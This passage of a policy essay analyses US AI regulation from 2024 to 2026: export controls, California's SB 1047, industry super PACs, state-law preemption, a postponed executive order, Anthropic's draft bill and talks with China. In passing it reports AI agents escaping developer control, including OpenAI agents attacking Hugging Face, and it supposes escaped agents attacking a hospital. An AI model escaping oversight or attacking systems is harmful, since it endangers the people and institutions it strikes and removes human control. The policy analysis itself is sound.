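Trump's policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed this in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the government received 25%. The H200's processing power is more than three times the limit in the 2023 rules.

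Neither framing explains the Treasury's 25% cut of the price. The payment doesn't make the sale any safer if the chips are like weapons, and the government has no obvious reason to charge for permission if they are ordinary products. David Sacks's argument that America wins when the world runs on its technology supports the sale but not the fee, which looks more like a bargain over money.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

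In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI its first recommendation. It wanted the government to give the leading AI and data centre companies long-term contracts, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the idea and also advised Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said China was racing towards AGI, but the commission offered little evidence of a Chinese AGI project.

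The original Manhattan Project was a secret military programme, and the government owned the bombs. The commission used the comparison to convey urgency, but it proposed paying private companies rather than putting the work under state control. Congress did not create the programme. A year later Trump also compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that order was about using AI for scientific research at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

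### SB 1047 and the industry's political funds

California's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and could have been sued if they neglected these duties and a catastrophe followed. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI argued that it could drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make the rules that affect national security. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

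Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He did not mention China in his veto message. He used a version of the tool framing, objecting that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It too applies only to models above a certain size, so if size had been his real objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. It probably mattered more that SB 53 requires much less of the companies and that fewer of them fought it.

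The industry has since become better organised. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC is a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Meta set up its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules.

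Leading the Future presents itself as a defence against Chinese dominance, but it does not rely on that argument with voters. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores used to work at Palantir, which Joe Lonsdale, one of the fund's donors, co-founded, and the fund's advertisements attacked him over the company's work for immigration enforcement.

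A fund like this can change policy without changing anyone's mind about AI. A legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars of hostile advertising may drop a safety bill they privately support. They can then cite China as a more respectable reason.

### The AI Action Plan and the fight over state laws

The Trump administration asked for public comments before writing its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In the plan, published in July 2025, the administration promised to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and export American AI to allies. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money.

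Trump wanted most of what is in the AI Action Plan before it appeared in July 2025. He had repealed Biden's AI order on his first day in office that January, and in February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. But the plan also contains measures that a government interested only in deregulation would have left out, such as testing frontier models for national security risks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Officials who avoid the word "safety" will often accept the same work when it is called security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the American equivalent became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and both kept testing models.

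Developers dislike following different rules in different states, and many want a federal law to override those rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block state AI regulation for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. But governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. Even senators who talked about beating China were unwilling to take powers away from their own states, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

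In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order instead. He set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the main decision was still up to Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state laws on frontier AI with federal ones.

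Semafor reported that OpenAI was promoting regulation in the states and that the White House had told the company it could go ahead. Officials would hardly have agreed to this if they had thought state rules would make the US lose the race with China. They seem to have objected mainly to rules the industry didn't like.

### The order Trump postponed for 12 days

Because of Anthropic's Mythos model, parts of the Trump administration came to believe that AI had become a serious danger to computer networks. Officials drafted an executive order, which Trump planned to sign on 21 May 2026 with technology executives present. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as about as modest as such an order could be. Most of it directed the government to protect its own systems. Developers could also choose to show the government a powerful model up to 90 days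 before giving it to other trusted partners. The text explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

The White House called off the signing ceremony for an executive order on AI about three hours before it was due to start, with some of the executives already on their way. Trump told reporters that he didn't like parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to endanger that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

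That was the stated reason, but there were others. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, telephoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's concern that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead. Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers" wanted the order. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several invited executives couldn't attend. The industry was divided, as Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the order, according to Fortune (2026).

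On 2 June Trump signed an AI executive order that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls nearly identical to the shelved version. The main change shortened the review window from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The China argument probably delayed the order and changed one number in it, the length of the review window. Trump signed the order 12 days later, which he wouldn't have done if he refused all regulation, and a half-empty ceremony alone wouldn't explain the change to the text. The shorter window fits his stated concern about speed, but the review was voluntary in both versions, so a company in a hurry could have declined the 90-day review too.

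Mythos had a larger effect. The administration had begun by repealing its predecessor's AI order, but now it was asking to see models before their release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a fundamental shift. The details of the new policy followed the weapon framing. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. In August the large developers agreed to a framework for these reviews, but the administration did not plan to publish it, Fortune reported. Outsiders therefore can't check which models it covers. Keeping the tests secret makes sense because they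 would show criminals what a model can do, but that reason applies less to the rules about which models are tested.

### Trump's autumn

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump responded by accepting that AI needed some regulation but blaming unnamed "negative forces" for warning about things he said wouldn't happen. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), which reported his remarks. The next day, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

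By the end of the month he had signed an agreement about AI safety. It followed a series of incidents in which developers lost control of AI agents, including an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed, along with Musk and Brockman. Each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

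The agreement leaves room for later laws, and its signatories and supporters disagree about whether any should follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. A voluntary agreement can make a law more likely by getting companies used to audits, or less likely by making the problem look solved.

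On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". The order changes only the framing, since it gives nobody new powers and takes none away. It could still cause confusion, because researchers who warn that people might lose control of superintelligence mean systems far more capable than a chatbot that helps people find federal services. If the government uses the same term for both, the warning sounds absurd.

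In October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists members including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Trump wants the group to keep America ahead, protect all Americans, and consult consumers and religious organisations as well as companies. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that Trump sees AI mainly as a matter of national security, although Clayton used to run the agency that regulates the stock market.

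Trump's tone softened further in November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported him telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Although he now described the danger very differently than he had in September, his opposition to binding rules had hardly changed.

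### Anthropic's draft bill

According to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026), Anthropic urged Congress in June 2026 not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override several kinds of state AI law, and many safety advocates thought the federal rules it offered in return were far from rigorous.

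The draft bill would require outside evaluators to check developers' models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

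Suppose testers found that a model would probably let criminals shut down a regional power grid once they had spent six months building tools around it. The damage could easily exceed $1 billion, but a judge might not call the risk imminent. By the time the risk was imminent, people might have copied the tools, and blocking the model would achieve little.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both would override state laws on frontier AI. But Anthropic's draft has no licensing for evaluators, so developers could choose the least demanding ones. It also requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer and its users, but does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim does credit the draft with better rules on company security and on AI that automates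 AI research.

He thinks it reads like business interests winning over safety. That is one explanation, but Anthropic also had an unusual reason to fear officials with broad powers. The government had just tried to exclude it from military work, and could use a power to block dangerous models against companies it disliked. A court hearing protects against this, though a bill could require a hearing without requiring the danger to be imminent. Hashim himself sees the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government.

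Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the part about state laws. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking for. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei later said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task. If so, the draft is weaker evidence of his own priorities, but it is still evidence of what the company's lobbyists thought worth asking for.

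### Talks with China and the Manchester Compact

The United States and China have agreed on very little about AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though it doesn't limit what either country builds. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, for example, officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident.

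Trump did not want to go further, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." He treats being ahead as a reason not to negotiate, which reverses Aschenbrenner's case for a lead. Gold (2026) points out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's.

Britain has framed AI as a matter of human control rather than national rivalry or military power. In a speech published by his office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

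The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most, but their membership also makes it hard to agree on anything strong. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI law, although in 2024 his party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Waiting for other countries is reasonable for a limit on the pace of development, which would do little if Britain adopted it alone. There is less reason to delay rules on incident reports, because Britain could require those reports from any company that sells AI there.

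### Does deregulation defeat itself?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri examines the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that giving up the rules would make sense only if deregulation produced a lasting lead, rules slowed innovation, and the extra speed made the country safer overall. He thinks all three are false.

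He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that permanently drops a safety rule may therefore gain an advantage that lasts only a few months. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD.

His third argument gives the article its title. Suppose the United States drops a rule that developers must test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. American companies release their models sooner, and some turn out to help. Terrorists can use them against Americans as easily as against anyone else. China sees the American releases and relaxes its own rules to keep up, so dangerous models appear there too, and terrorists anywhere can get them. Each government has made its own people less safe while trying to protect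 them from the other. In the longer term, Abiri fears that both would rush to release AGI they couldn't control.

The usual reply is that rules binding only one side make it lose the lead. The small gap between American and Chinese models supports this reply as much as it supports Abiri's argument, since a short delay can erase a slight lead. His car example is also imperfect, because emission standards apply to every car sold in a country, including imports, whereas an American rule about training models doesn't bind a laboratory in Beijing.

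How much a government review shortens a lead depends on the rule. If American developers were six months ahead and each new model had to wait 30 days for review, every release would move back by a month. The delay wouldn't grow, because developers could train the next model while the government tested the last one, so the lead would fall to five months and stay there. A 90-day review would cut it to three months. Research could be delayed less than releases, since developers can use a model internally during the review, although lost sales might leave them with less money for training.

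The delay grows if the testers can't keep up. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, CAISI would have to test about two models at a time with 30-day reviews, and about six with 90-day reviews. If it could test only one at a time, the queue would get longer every month. In that case, hiring more testers would do more for American competitiveness than abolishing the review.

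Another problem with the reply is that the other side has rules too. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with regulators. The assessment mostly covers political content, so it does little to prevent a catastrophe, but Chinese developers still have to spend time on it.

Abiri is most convincing about rules that protect the country that adopts them, such as guarding model weights from thieves, screening orders for synthetic DNA and reporting incidents, which all make Americans safer whatever China does. His critics have their best case against direct limits on the pace of development, which may achieve little if a rival ignores them. In political debate, people often group both kinds of rule together as "regulation" and so use a good objection to limits on pace to defeat the protective rules.

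### Which decisions the framing changed

A framing probably changed a decision if the people in charge did something they had not already wanted to do, especially if it hurt their allies. If they had wanted it for years and their donors benefited, the framing was more likely a justification. Some of the decisions are easier to judge than others:

| Decision | Who wanted it anyway | Who bore the cost | Likely effect of the framing |
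|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | Officials worried about China, few companies | Nvidia and other American suppliers | Weapon framing probably changed the decision |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Large developers and investors | The public, if the bill would have worked | Tool framing mostly justified it |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Trump and most of the industry | Communities near data centres, and anyone the repealed rules protected | Race framing mostly justified it |
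| Ten-year block on state laws, 2025 | Large developers | The states | Race framing failed |
| H200 sales, 2025–26 | Nvidia and Sacks | Chinese chipmakers, and possibly American security | Tool framing mostly justified them |
| Model reviews, June 2026 | Some officials, Anthropic and OpenAI | Developers, slightly | Weapon framing and Mythos changed the policy; race framing shortened the reviews |

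The 2022 controls are the best candidate for a case where framing affected policy, but there is another possible explanation. Washington had been getting tougher on Chinese technology since Trump's first term, when it restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei. Officials might have restricted advanced chips even if nobody had compared AI to a weapon. Early drafts of the controls could help to settle this. If they covered all advanced chips and officials later narrowed them to chips useful for AI, the fear of AI shaped the policy. If they targeted AI from the start, the next step would be to check whether the officials had opposed such controls before they became worried about AI.

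Notes of the calls on 20 and 21 May would be the most useful evidence about the June 2026 order. They might show whether Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg talked about China, their companies or licensing, and whether Trump had doubts before they called.

Another test is whether a politician's position changes when the facts do. Someone who opposes safety reviews only because China is close behind should accept longer reviews if the American lead grows. Trump said in September that the United States was leading "by a lot" but still wanted no limits.
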